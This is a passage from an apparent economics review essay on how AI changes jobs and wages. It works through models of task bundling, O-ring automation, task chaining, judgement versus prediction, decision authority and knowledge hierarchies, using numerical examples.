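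The employment result looks less secure. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of the exposure literature, reports a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries. They found that automation that lowers the expertise required predicts stagnant wages and job losses, whereas Autor and Thompson's model implies job growth. The finding is tentative because it covers only 39 countries. It could mean that newcomers take years to enter these jobs, or that demand is less elastic than the model assumes. Either way, it would be unwise to assume that employment will grow when jobs become easier.

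In the model, AI's effect on the consultant who writes the ten-hour report depends on whether drafting is the hardest part to learn. If learning to write a good report takes longer than learning to specify and check one, AI that drafts will let more people into consulting and lower the pay. If drafting is easier to learn, fewer people will qualify for the job made up of the remaining four hours of work. So keeping the decisions protects a worker only if deciding well is harder to learn than the work AI has taken over.

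### Weak and strong bundles

Autor and Thompson take bundles as given but offer an example of why they exist. Professionals file their own travel expenses because only the traveller knows why she spent the money. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) centres on the cost of splitting a job.

In their model, a job has two tasks. AI can either help the person with one of them or do that task alone, leaving the person with the other. In a weak bundle, separating the tasks costs the firm little, so it gives one to AI and the person's job gets narrower. The displacement effect then applies as in the task view, if demand for the product is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, the tasks can't be reallocated independently, so AI makes the person better at the job but doesn't remove her from it, and she keeps her share of the revenue.

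Briefly's *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'*, a summary of the research, lists what makes a bundle strong. One person may have to accept liability for all the tasks, as when an engineer who signs off a bridge is responsible for both the calculations and the design. Doing one task may make a person better at another, as when a teacher learns from marking essays what to explain next. Or the tasks may need shared context. A divorce lawyer who has sat through the meetings knows which clause her client will never accept, and it would take her a long time to explain everything she has learned to someone else.

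*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, examines jobs in which doing one task makes a worker better at others. The worker has a reason to keep doing some of a task even when a machine could do it, because otherwise she would get worse at the tasks machines can't do. Automating the first few of these tasks therefore adds little or nothing to output, but automating the rest adds more because she no longer needs the practice. A job like this might look untouched by AI for a long time and then change quickly.

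Bundle strength is harder to measure than exposure. A language model can use a task description to rate what AI could do, but the description doesn't show how much would go wrong if two people did the work instead of one. Researchers may also mistake a bundle for a strong one because nobody has tried to split it.

### When a machine takes one task of three

The word "bundle" also covers tasks connected in another way, where the quality of one determines how much the others are worth. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, output is the product of the qualities of all the tasks, so doing one task badly can make the whole output worthless.

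Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) applies this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among her tasks. The economist Alex Imas sets out their equations in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* In their model, the quality of a task done by hand is proportional to the time spent on it, and a machine does a task at a fixed quality, θ, for a fixed rent.

Take three tasks, each with a quality equal to its share of the worker's time. By hand, she does best to divide her time equally, so output is

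1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27

If a machine takes one task, she can give half her time to each of the other two:

θ × 1/2 × 1/2 = θ/4

Output rises if θ is above 4/27, or about 0.15, although the worker managed 0.33 on the same task. A machine less than half as good as she is can still raise output, because she then does the other two tasks better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. The 4/27 threshold assumes the machine is free. Otherwise, the gain in output also has to cover the rent.

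By the same arithmetic, a second free machine raises output once θ exceeds 1/4. The worker then spends all her time on the last task and does it at a quality of 1, so a third machine improves on her only if its quality exceeds 1. Each automated task gives her more time for the remaining ones, which raises the quality a machine needs to match her.

When machines must be rented, a small improvement in their quality can lead a firm to automate several tasks at once. Suppose each machine costs 0.1, in units of output. At a quality of 0.45, no combination of machines is worth renting. At 0.5, one machine still isn't worth renting, because it raises output from 0.037 to 0.125, a gain smaller than the rent. Two machines raise output to 0.25, which leaves 0.05 after rent, more than the worker produced alone. The firm therefore goes from automating nothing to automating two of the three tasks, so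 the lack of automation at 0.45 did not mean that the job was safe.

The firm may also replace the worker in her last task before machine quality reaches the threshold of 1, because replacing her saves her wage. At a quality of 0.9, she and two machines produce 0.81, or 0.61 after rent. Three machines produce 0.73, or 0.43 after rent. If her wage is above 0.18, the firm does better without her, even though the machine is worse at her task. The more focusing raises her wage, the more the firm saves by replacing her. Gans accepts in his essay on the last ten per cent that wages become less predictable once full automation is credible, because the firm then has an alternative to the worker.

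Imas argues that a company that spends $10 million to automate a job's only remaining task can then dismiss the worker, which it couldn't do after automating one task out of twenty. This incentive makes him more worried about lorry drivers, who mostly do one thing, than about management consultants, whose exposure scores are higher but whose jobs contain seven or eight tasks that depend on each other. A commenter on his essay replied that white-collar workers would then become more and more valuable until they suddenly stopped being valuable.

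Counting tasks is an unreliable way to compare jobs, since a task can be defined as broadly or as narrowly as one likes. Driving a lorry is one task or several, depending on whether route planning, watching the road and handling a breakdown count separately. Imas's comparison works only if a firm would have to automate each task separately.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. A lawyer who spends twice as long on a client meeting doesn't usually give advice that is twice as good. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the worker's original quality on each task is 0.58, and a free machine has to reach 0.38 to raise output, which is two-thirds of her quality instead of less than half. If extra time added nothing, the machine would have to be as good as she was. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) points out that most models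 of this kind, including Autor and Thompson's, let workers shift effort between tasks without loss, which someone who has spent years drafting may not be able to do.

The focus mechanism also works only if customers will pay for better work. In the earlier arithmetic, the consultant used the time saved to write more reports. Here she would spend all ten hours on one report to make it better, which helps her only if her clients can recognize the improvement.

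### Winners and losers with the same job title

Colleagues whose tasks have changed in the same way may still fare differently. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) replace the single scale of expertise with a separate skill level for each task. A worker's wage depends on how good she is at the tasks her occupation requires, weighted by the time each one takes. When AI takes over a task, she spends proportionately more time on the others, so her skill at those tasks has more effect on her wage.

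Say document work takes up 40% of a law job and client work 60%. Lawyer A is 65% more productive than average at documents and average with clients. Lawyer B is average at documents and 65% more productive than average with clients. A earns 22% more than an average lawyer, and B earns 35% more. If AI takes over the document work, A's advantage disappears and her pay falls by 18%, while B's rises by 22%. The example leaves out changes in the price of legal services, which would affect both lawyers. In general, a worker gains from the shift if she was worse at the automated task than at the rest of her job.

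To estimate the skills of real workers, Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 official task descriptions into 38 types and had a language model estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each type. They then used the wages and job changes of the same Americans whom Althoff and Reichardt studied. For instance, if someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, they can infer her coding skill from her pay as an engineer and her writing skill from her pay as an economist. Workers spend more than half their time on a single type of task in only 2% of occupations, so in nearly every job they would have other tasks to shift towards if one type were automated.

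In the 2025 version, AI automates mainly information processing. Office workers who had chosen their jobs because they were good at information processing leave and lose income. Their colleagues who are better with customers or at coordinating people stay and gain. The largest gains go to newcomers who had been kept out because the jobs required information processing. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises, but largely because different people now do the jobs.

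That version held the prices of what occupations produce fixed. In slides presented in June 2026, Freund and Mann let these prices adjust, and the pattern changes somewhat. On average, moderate exposure now helps workers and high exposure harms them. The biggest gains and losses are both among people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Some of the losers stay because AI has also reduced what they could earn in the jobs they would otherwise move to. Social skills become more valuable and analytical skills less valuable, and low earners do slightly better than high earners.

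These are scenarios, not observations. Freund and Mann assume that AI automates each type of task to the extent of its exposure score, so any weaknesses in those scores carry over to their results. The division into winners and losers seems more reliable than the averages, because it arises from differences in what people with the same job title are good at. Those differences also mean that workers with decision roles don't necessarily gain. A partner who rose through brilliant drafting but is mediocre at working out what clients want could keep the role and still lose out.

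### Redrawing the job

All of these models except Garicano and colleagues' hold the boundaries of the job fixed while machines take over some of its tasks, but in practice a firm can regroup the tasks that remain. Gans gives the example of a hospital where a radiologist classifies images and consults with other doctors, while a technician handles quality assurance. If AI starts to read the images, the hospital could combine consulting and supervising the AI in one broad clinical role. Or it could have a senior doctor only consult and hire a specialist to monitor the AI. Different people would gain from the same technology in each case.

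*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models how a competitive labour market sets these boundaries. A job pays the rate for its most expert task, so a hospital that has a surgeon fill in forms pays a surgeon's wage for clerical work. Giving the forms to someone else saves money, but that person first has to reconstruct what the surgeon did. In the model, job boundaries settle where the extra wages balance the cost of that reconstruction.

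Automation can move the boundary between jobs in either direction. If the machine has a standard interface that lets anyone give it work and use the results, the job splits. If only someone who knows the case can operate the machine, jobs below the top rank tend to widen. AI can also redraw jobs without automating anything, because a good summary of earlier work makes it easier to pass a case on. Gans finds that gradual improvements change what people do far more than they reduce costs, because a firm that already has the lowest-cost arrangement saves very little by moving a boundary slightly. Work could therefore change considerably before productivity figures show it.

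*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also considers the order in which people do their tasks. It describes a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI can do several consecutive tasks as a chain, and the person checks only the last result. If that result is wrong, the AI starts the chain again.

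Suppose building the analysis takes her 30 minutes by hand. AI succeeds at it 80% of the time and checking takes 40 minutes, so getting a correct analysis from AI takes 50 minutes on average. If the analysis were on its own, she should do it herself. When AI drafts the report, it gets it right 90% of the time and checking takes an hour, for an average of 67 minutes. Doing the analysis by hand and leaving the drafting to AI therefore takes 97 minutes in total. If AI does both and she checks only the report, both steps succeed 72% of the time, and getting a correct report takes 83 minutes on average. The analysis goes to AI even though she is better at it, because it comes just before a task that AI does well.

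This holds only if she can tell from the report whether the analysis was right. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking the report takes the same effort whether or not AI also did the analysis. That seems optimistic in auditing or medicine, where a neat report can be based on a wrong calculation. If she had to check the analysis too, at 100 minutes per attempt, the chain would average 139 minutes and she would go back to doing it by hand. Checking can easily become the bottleneck, as code review has at some software firms.

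Actual use of AI fits the chain model fairly well. Demirer and colleagues combined exposure scores with records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for, and looked at where the AI tasks fall in the sequence of work. AI tasks occur in consecutive runs more often than by chance. AI is more likely to do a given task where it also does the neighbouring ones, and it does less of the work where the exposed tasks are scattered. The researchers used a language model to guess the order of tasks in American occupations. They found the same patterns in 525 groups of business processes whose order practitioners had written down, though they could match these processes to the AI data only roughly.

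They did not test what happens to job boundaries, because firms have had too little time to redraw them. In theory the effect could go in either direction, as their small example helps to show. Three tasks require skill levels of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 hours. Handing work over takes 3 hours after the first task and half an hour after the second. A job's wage bill is the total skill it requires multiplied by its total hours, including handover time. Before AI, it is cheapest to give the first two tasks to one worker and the third to another. Now suppose AI does the first task and a person with a skill level of 1 checks it. The last two columns extend the example to a slow check and a quick one.

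| Job design | Before AI | AI does task 1, checking takes 1 hour | AI does task 1, checking takes 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate jobs | 18.5 | 10.5 | 9.75 |
| Tasks 1 and 2 together | 18 | 11 | 9.5 |
| Tasks 2 and 3 together | 24 | 16 | 15.25 |
| One job | 30 | 20 | 17 |

With the slow check, the firm splits the shared job, because a handover no longer wastes an expensive worker's time. With the quick check, it keeps the two tasks together, because checking takes too little time to justify a separate job. Knowing that AI can do task 1 is not enough to predict which will happen.

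Some early evidence comes from freelance work, where clients can create a new kind of job simply by posting it. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork, compares postings that involve AI with other postings. Clients request slightly more tasks in the AI-related postings, 3.35 on average compared with 3.19 in the others. About 8.4% of the task pairs in AI-related postings are combinations that clients rarely requested before generative AI, compared with 2.4% in other postings. Nearly all of these unusual pairs join two tasks that were each common before, and most often one of the two is an AI task such as generating video.

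The study shows that clients are adding AI work to older kinds of work. Chin and colleagues caution that it does not show clients recombining the older tasks with one another. So far the new bundles seem to bring more work but hardly any more pay per hour. For similar kinds of work, fixed-price budgets are about 52% higher in AI-related postings, and freelancers on hourly contracts work about 41% more hours, but the hourly rate is only about 1.5% higher.

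### Whom the bundle protects

If firms can redraw jobs, a strong bundle may protect some people in an occupation and not others. Gans derives this result, showing that the top job can survive while the less expert role that once included the automated task disappears.

Demirer and colleagues explain why such junior roles exist in *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (2025), an earlier draft of their work. If one worker did both a long, easy task and the short, difficult one next to it, she would spend most of her time on work worth far less than her pay. In the consultant's report, a senior paid $200 an hour would cost the firm $1,200 for the six hours of drafting. A junior paid $50 an hour would cost $300, plus perhaps an hour of the senior's time to explain the job, for a total of $500. If AI produces the draft for almost nothing and needs the same explanation,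 the cost falls to about $200, and the firm has no reason to keep the junior.

The features that make a bundle strong are all in the senior's job. She signs the report, knows the client, and writes better specifications because of what she learns in meetings. A firm that employs juniors has already separated the drafting from this work, since the senior sends instructions and the junior returns a draft. AI can therefore take over the junior's part without anyone having to redesign the work. Calling consulting or law a strong-bundle occupation obscures this, because the label describes the partner's job and not the associate's.

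Firms could instead widen the junior's job. In their slides, Freund and Mann quote a *Financial Times* report in which junior lawyers who no longer review documents spend the time with clients and on more sophisticated legal work. On Autor and Thompson's scale, only juniors who already have the expertise for the harder tasks can make this change. In Freund and Mann's model, it depends on whether a particular junior is good with clients. Neither model implies that there will be enough such work for everyone who used to draft.

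The senior's protection may not be permanent either. Software that records meetings and summarises a case makes context easier to share, which weakens one of the reasons her tasks stay in one job. Liability will probably last longer, since it depends on the law rather than on what machines can do. But it preserves the need for a signature more than the number of people who sign. In Gupta and Kumar's example, one person corrects the books for fifty automated systems, and a single consultant might similarly answer for many more reports.

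## The judgement view: cheaper prediction and execution make deciding more valuable

In the bundling models, the senior consultant keeps her job because her tasks are costly to separate. The judgement view gives a more optimistic reason. When something gets cheaper, demand rises for the things people use with it. Cheaper flights, for example, increase demand for hotels. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) applies this to AI. A prediction has no value until somebody decides what to do about it, so cheaper predictions should make good decision-makers more valuable.

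Their example is a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knows whether the payment is fraudulent, it needs to know only which result is better, so it refuses a fraudulent payment and approves a legitimate one. If it isn't sure, it also needs to know how much it loses by refusing an honest customer and how much by paying a thief. The three economists call working out these payoffs judgement, and it takes time and effort.

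### What a mistake costs

Suppose a reviewer at a law firm reads contract clauses, 10% of which are harmful. Accepting a harmful clause costs the client 100. Escalating a clause to a specialist costs 5, and the specialist always catches the harm. Accepting everything costs 10 per clause on average, and escalating everything costs 5, so without further information she should escalate everything.

Now an AI sorts the clauses into two piles, one with a 1% risk of harm and one with a 50% risk. About 18% of clauses must be in the risky pile for the average risk to stay at 10%. She escalates those and accepts the rest. Averaged over all clauses, escalation costs 0.9 and missed harm costs 0.8, so the total cost per clause falls from 5 to about 1.7.

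A colleague who believes a miss costs only 8 gains nothing from the same AI. Even at a 50% risk, he expects to lose 4 by accepting, less than the 5 it costs to escalate. He accepts every clause with or without the AI, and the client loses 10 per clause. Someone who believes a miss costs 600 escalates everything, because even at a 1% risk he expects to lose 6 by accepting.

| What the reviewer thinks a miss costs | Actual cost per clause, no AI | AI that sorts into 1% and 50% | AI that is always right |
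|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (correct) | 5 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 600 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

Knowing the true cost of a miss, rather than putting it at 8 as the colleague does, is worth 5 per clause without the AI and 8.3 with it, which illustrates the judgement view. This advantage disappears if the AI becomes perfect, because then, as with the bank, it is enough to know that a harmful clause is worse than an escalation. The reviewer also doesn't need very good judgement, because anyone who puts the cost of a miss between 10 and 500 makes the same choices as she does once the AI has sorted the clauses. Many people may therefore be able to supply the judgement that has become more valuable to the firm.

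The example also shows why accuracy is a poor guide to an AI's usefulness. If the AI had to label each clause harmful or harmless, it would be right 90% of the time, which is no better than labelling every clause harmless. *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* (Bryan and Gans, 2026) shows more generally that developers who maximise accuracy alone usually don't produce the most valuable AI for people who combine its predictions with their own checks.

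### When prediction and judgement compete

In the 2019 model, a person chooses between a safe option and a risky one, and has to think about each possible situation to learn whether the risk is worth taking in it. A prediction tells her which situation she is in, so she has less to think about. If thinking is very slow, she takes the safe option anyway and the prediction doesn't help her. If it is very quick, she would have thought about more than one situation even without the AI, and better judgement then helps her more without predictions than with them. Between these extremes, predictions and better judgement make each other more valuable.

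The kind of judgement matters too. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish people who are good at noticing hidden benefits from those who are good at noticing hidden costs. Suppose a lawyer can settle a case for 60 or go to court, where she has an even chance of winning 100 or nothing. Court is worth 50 on average, so she settles. If she notices that a win would also set a precedent worth 50 to the client, court is worth 75 and she goes to court instead. Noticing a hidden cost of going to court would not change her decision, because she was already going to settle.

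If an AI predicts a win, the lawyer goes to court whether or not she has noticed the precedent. Now only a hidden cost can change her mind. If a win would bring publicity that costs the client 50, she should settle. Better prediction has therefore made it less valuable to spot benefits and more valuable to spot costs. A firm that used to promote lawyers for recognising promising cases might do better to promote those who notice what could go wrong.

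### Opportunity judgement and payoff judgement

Language models can predict what a report should say and also write it. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) extends the theory to tools that help with execution. The title comes from Steve Jobs, who compared computers to bicycles because they let people go further with less effort.

They distinguish two kinds of judgement. *Opportunity judgement* is the ability to recognise a chance to start or improve something. *Payoff judgement* is the ability to know which action to take in a given situation. In the ten-hour consulting job, noticing that the client should be asking about suppliers rather than prices is opportunity judgement. Knowing whether the draft is good enough to send and what a missed clause costs is payoff judgement.

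In the simplest version of the model, a worker improves a piece of work in rounds until she can't think of anything else to improve. The value of the whole process is

V = γM / (1 − γ)

V is the expected value of the work before she starts. γ is the probability that she spots an opportunity in any round, which measures her opportunity judgement. M is the net benefit of acting on one opportunity, or the value of the improvement minus the cost of her effort. The formula follows from V = γ(M + V), because with probability γ she finds an improvement, gains M, and can again expect V from the rounds that follow.

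With a γ of 0.5 she makes one improvement on average, with 0.8 she makes four, and with 0.9 she makes nine. If a better tool raises M from 1 to 1.5, the value of her work rises by 0.5, 2 and 4.5 respectively. A better tool always raises the value of opportunity judgement, because it makes each opportunity worth more and people with a high γ find more of them.

This isn't always true of payoff judgement. In the fuller model,

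M = pαΔ − c

where p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, Δ is what a success can be worth, c is the cost of effort, and α is the probability that the worker knows how to turn a success into value. α measures payoff judgement. Raising it is worth more when p is higher, since there are more successes to make use of. A tool raises p for a given amount of effort, but it also tempts people to make less effort, so p can fall.

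Suppose a consultant who drafts carefully by hand succeeds 90% of the time, at an effort cost of 30, and a success can be worth 100. With AI she only skims the draft, so she succeeds 80% of the time at an effort cost of 5. M rises from 60 to 75 if her α is 1, and from 15 to 35 if it is 0.5. She is better off in both cases, but the gap between them, which is the value of better payoff judgement, falls from 45 to 40. If she had used the AI to reach 95% instead, the gap would have risen to 47.5. In the formula that Agrawal and colleagues use for most of their later results, the two effects cancel exactly, so the tool doesn't change the value of payoff judgement.

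They use the same formula to explain why AI might first narrow and then widen the gaps between workers. In the formula, the tool helps people who execute badly more than people who execute well. For example, a skilled drafter might create 1 unit of value per opportunity and find one opportunity per job, while a weaker drafter creates only 0.6 units but finds 1.5 opportunities. Their totals per job are 1 and 0.9. A weak tool brings them level. A stronger tool, which adds 0.3 units per opportunity for the skilled drafter and 0.5 for the weaker one, raises the totals to 1.3 and 1.65. The gap reopens, with the weaker drafter now ahead because they have better judgement and find more opportunities.

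This pattern holds only if people differ enough in execution skill relative to how much they differ in opportunity judgement, and nobody has measured either well. Agrawal and colleagues found little research that separates the two, apart from a debating experiment in which AI improved weaker speakers' clarity and stronger speakers' arguments. They also cite Florenta Teodoridis's study of Microsoft's Kinect, which gave researchers cheap machine vision. Specialists in machine vision published less after its release, and generalists who could see uses for it benefited more. Exposure scores would have missed this because lists of tasks seldom include spotting opportunities.

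### When a firm can write the judgement down

A firm can automate a decision once somebody has specified in advance what to do in each situation. In the clause example, a miss costs 100 and an escalation costs 5, so the firm should escalate any clause with a risk above 5%. The partner who worked out those two costs may have saved clients a great deal of money, but she only has to do it once. Software can then apply the 5% rule to every clause without reviewers deciding which ones to escalate, so a judgement can be very valuable and still provide very few jobs.

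People keep more of the work if the costs differ from case to case. A missed clause might cost a client such as a bank 1,000, because the bank could lose its licence. The 5% rule would still accept the low-risk pile, for a total cost of about 9.1 per clause, while escalating everything would cost 5. Someone who knows the bank's cost saves 4.1 per clause, at least until the firm enters that figure into the software.

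In 2019 Agrawal and colleagues speculated about which decisions people would keep. In common situations, firms learn the best response and program it. In very rare ones, no useful prediction is available, so the best anyone can do is follow a default, which a machine can also do. People would therefore keep the decisions in situations that are common enough to predict but too uncommon for anyone to have worked out the best response. Most economists instead expect people to keep the most complex work.

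Better AI makes more situations predictable, which creates work for people with judgement. It also gives firms more decisions to study and eventually program. Whether the human share grows depends on which happens faster. Pay may also change, as Agrawal and colleagues expect firms to assess such work more subjectively. A firm that could define good judgement precisely enough for a contract could also program it.

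The 2025 paper quantifies the loss from fixing the judgement in advance. Suppose a person's γ is 0.8, and an automated system, which can't adapt its criteria to the case, spots only nine-tenths as many opportunities per round. The system's γ is then 0.72, and it makes 2.6 improvements on average, compared with the person's four. To match the person, it needs to gain 56% more from each improvement, which may be possible if it costs much less to run.

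Agrawal and colleagues conclude from this that progress in AI could lead to less automation, which they call a paradox. Better tools make a person with judgement more productive, which raises the standard that full automation has to meet. They point out that AT&T took nearly a century to automate its telephone switchboards completely.

The paradox holds only if the tools improve while the automated system does not. In practice, the same language model often powers both. If the system came to spot 98% as many opportunities per round as the person, it would need only 10% more from each improvement. Switchboards also became automatic eventually, and in another paper the three economists note that the operator's job, which once employed over 200,000 Americans, has almost disappeared.

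### Why a firm might let the weaker decision-maker decide

So far people have kept decisions because they judge better than machines. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) give another reason that applies even when people don't judge better, which is that people work harder at finding out what to do when they have the final say.

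In Athey and colleagues' model, a firm chooses whether an employee or an AI has the final say over which project to pursue. The AI picks the project that is best for the firm, while the employee picks the one she likes best, which is worth somewhat less to the firm. Either may fail to find an answer, in which case the other's suggestion goes ahead. The employee's chance of finding one depends on her effort. If the AI has the final say, her work matters only when the AI fails, so she makes less effort, which Athey and colleagues compare to falling asleep at the wheel.

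Suppose the firm's best project is worth 100 to it and the employee's favourite 90, and she gets half as much satisfaction from the AI's choice as from her own. With a simple assumption about how tiring effort is, the model gives these results:

| How often the AI finds the best project | Employee's success rate if she decides | Employee's success rate if the AI decides | Firm's return if she decides | Firm's return if the AI decides |
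|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 30% | 68.0 | 63.5 |
| 80% | 36% | 12% | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| 90% | 33% | 6% | 90.0 | 90.5 |

At 80%, the AI finds an answer more than twice as often as the employee does, and its answers suit the firm better. The firm should still leave the decision to her, because she would almost stop trying if the AI decided. At 90%, her effort no longer matters enough to justify leaving the decision to her, and the firm should give it to the AI.

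The employee's effort falls as the AI improves, even if she keeps the final say, so a firm may prefer a worse AI. If effort were easy enough for her that she always succeeded without help, the firm would earn 90 with no AI but only 80 with an AI that worked half the time. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards projects the employee dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid them.

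If the firm uses both a person and an AI, the argument explains which of them should decide, but it is a weaker reason to employ the person. An AI alone would earn the firm 50, 80 or 90 in the three rows of the table. Adding the employee raises those earnings by 18, 3.6 and 0.5 respectively. The model leaves out her wage, as well as bonuses and other ways of encouraging effort.

A person who has the final say may not use it. In their 2018 paper, Agrawal and colleagues consider someone who is responsible for many decisions and judges each one less well the more of them she attends to. She does best to concentrate on those with the most at stake and let the machine's prediction settle the rest, including some she would have improved, even though she still formally makes them all.

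Better tools can also change which colleague should be in charge. When tools reduce differences in execution, Agrawal and colleagues expect control to move towards people with better judgement, as it moved from typesetters to editors with desktop publishing. They do not treat this as certain, and in the one example they solve completely, better tools have no effect on who should be in control.

### The Turing Trap and the Turing Transformation

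Even if judgement becomes more valuable, it matters who can supply it. Economists disagree about who can, partly because they disagree about what happens when AI imitates a specialist.

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed to test a machine by whether people could distinguish its answers from a human's. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argued that the goal of imitating people has led researchers and companies to build substitutes for them, and that this leaves workers dependent on whoever controls the machines. He expected AI to create far more value by doing what people can't, because that makes new products and services possible. He therefore wanted researchers to replace the Turing test with benchmarks for systems that exceed what humans could do alone.

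Agrawal and colleagues reply that AI that imitates specialists can be good for everyone else. They call this the Turing Transformation, and the London taxi drivers are their main example. Medicine could be a bigger one. Diagnosis is a form of prediction, and perhaps the main skill that distinguishes doctors from other medical staff. In 2021, the United States had 760,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons, with median pay above $200,000, and 3 million for registered nurses. AI that diagnosed well could make doctors' training less valuable and let nurses, pharmacists and paramedics do more. Similarly, machine translation is bad for translators, but it raised eBay sellers' exports by 17.5%.

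The three economists also question whether AI that extends human abilities is as good for workers as Brynjolfsson hopes. Personal computers and the internet mostly did things that people couldn't do, yet both increased inequality because educated workers were best placed to use them. This is a strong argument against judging a technology by its designers' intentions. The positive examples are weaker evidence, because the one about nurses is a forecast and the economists call it an open question whether such cases will be typical.

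Their model even supports part of Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power. Suppose a skilled worker produces 1 unit, and the firm could instead hire an unskilled worker for 0.4 and give him an AI, with which he would produce 0.5 after the AI's cost. Switching would be wasteful because it would cut the surplus from 0.6 to 0.1. But the firm can now threaten to switch, which limits the skilled worker's pay to 0.9 and may lower it even if the firm never installs the AI.

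Whether the result is a trap or a transformation depends largely on what work remains after the AI has done the specialist's task. Nurses gain from automated diagnosis only if they can choose a treatment and the law lets them prescribe it. In the 2025 paper's terms, they need a high α. If choosing a treatment is as hard to learn as diagnosis was, the expertise barriers described by the bundling view keep nurses out of this work. If it is easy, nurses can do the work, but so can many others, and competition limits their pay. The same happens at the law firm if many paralegals can tell that a missed clause costs somewhere between 10 and 500. Clients gain and paralegals may gain, while the lawyers who used to review clauses lose.

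### Learning judgement from past decisions

This view depends on machines being worse at judgement than at prediction. Agrawal and colleagues assumed this in 2019, on the grounds that AI had no way to work out what people value. But if a company keeps records of what people decided, a machine can learn to predict what they would decide next. Goldfarb recalls in the Justified Posteriors podcast interview *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines* that Prat raised this objection in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019), published with the chapter by Agrawal and colleagues.

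The clause example shows how easy this could be. Suppose the records show that a reviewer escalates clauses with a risk above 5% and accepts the rest. If an escalation costs 5, she must think that a miss costs about 100, and a machine could work out that figure without understanding her reasons for it.

Goldfarb accepts that with enough data "you can learn to predict judgment", and that people would then move on to other decisions. But he says that there may never be enough data for some kinds of judgement, that people's tastes change, and that records don't show what would have happened if someone had decided differently. He adds that much of what an organisation wants is implicit. He describes a manager at a large healthcare organisation who hears from at least 20 AI vendors a week and picks one or two. The manager knows which decisions his colleagues will hand over, who has the power to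 resist, and who would be unhappy but unable to do anything about it, and little of this is in any database.

Some of these obstacles are serious. A machine that learned from the reviewer who thought a miss cost 8 would copy his mistake, and the records might not reveal it for years. But the economist Andrey Fradkin, one of the podcast's hosts, pointed out that people can't see what would have happened either, and Goldfarb agreed. A new manager also has to learn what her organisation wants from incomplete evidence. Goldfarb says he, at least, did not anticipate in 2018 how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems, which is a reason to be cautious about any list of things machines can't learn.

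His final argument is that people will always have to tell the machines built to serve them what they want. This is probably right, but it protects customers better than professionals. A client knows what she wants from a report, and she now pays a consultant partly to work out what that implies. If she can tell software what she wants and it can infer the rest, her own judgement will still be essential, but she will no longer need the consultant's.

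## The hierarchy view: the effect depends on whether AI may work alone

Economists who hold the hierarchy view start from the fact that experts have limited time, and they explain firms as a way to keep routine problems away from the people who know most. AI can save experts' time by answering junior staff's questions or by taking over their projects. Junior staff tend to gain when AI answers their questions and lose when it takes over their projects, while the effects on experts are roughly the reverse.

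### One solver and four workers

In Garicano's 2000 model, workers who get stuck ask a more knowledgeable solver. Because much of the knowledge is tacit, nobody can tell in advance who can solve a given problem, so the worker has to try it first. *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005) added differences in ability to study who becomes a worker, who becomes a solver and what each earns.

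In a simple version, each project comes with one problem, whose difficulty is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A person's knowledge, z, is also a number between 0 and 1, and she solves every problem that is less difficult than that. Someone with knowledge of 0.5 therefore solves half of the problems she meets. A solved problem yields one unit of output and an unsolved one yields nothing. Each request for help takes up a share h of the solver's time, even if she doesn't know the answer. Since workers get stuck on a fraction 1 − z of their projects, one solver can support

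n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

of them. If z and h are both 0.5, that is four workers. Two of the four get stuck, and each request takes half of the solver's time. If the solver's knowledge is 0.9, the team solves 90% of its problems and produces 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 units. The same five people working alone would produce 4 × 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.9. The team does better because the solver spends no time on easy problems.

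In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard used the earnings and organisation of American lawyers to estimate that hierarchy raises the industry's output by at least 30%. The estimate depends on the model itself, but it suggests that the gain in the example is plausible.

A firm can save on wages by hiring less knowledgeable workers, but these workers ask for help more often. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) finds that firms rely more on managers' help when communication takes less time. In the example, halving the time needed to help with each problem would let the same solver support eight workers instead of four.

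### Adding AI to the team

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI agents to this economy. Each agent needs one unit of computing power, and all of them have the same knowledge. *Autonomous* AI can carry a project through by itself, and can also give advice. *Non-autonomous* AI can only advise a person. This makes five kinds of firm possible:

| Who takes on the projects | Who helps when they get stuck | Possible if AI can only advise? |
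|---|---|---|
| One person | Nobody | Yes |
| People | A more knowledgeable person | Yes |
| People | AI | Yes |
| AI | Nobody | No |
| AI | A more knowledgeable person | No |

No firm has AI advising AI, because the adviser would know nothing that the worker didn't.

The two economists assume that computing power is so abundant relative to people's time that some AI agents always work alone. An agent that solves half of its problems earns 0.5 working alone, so competition sets its rent at 0.5 even when it works for a human solver.

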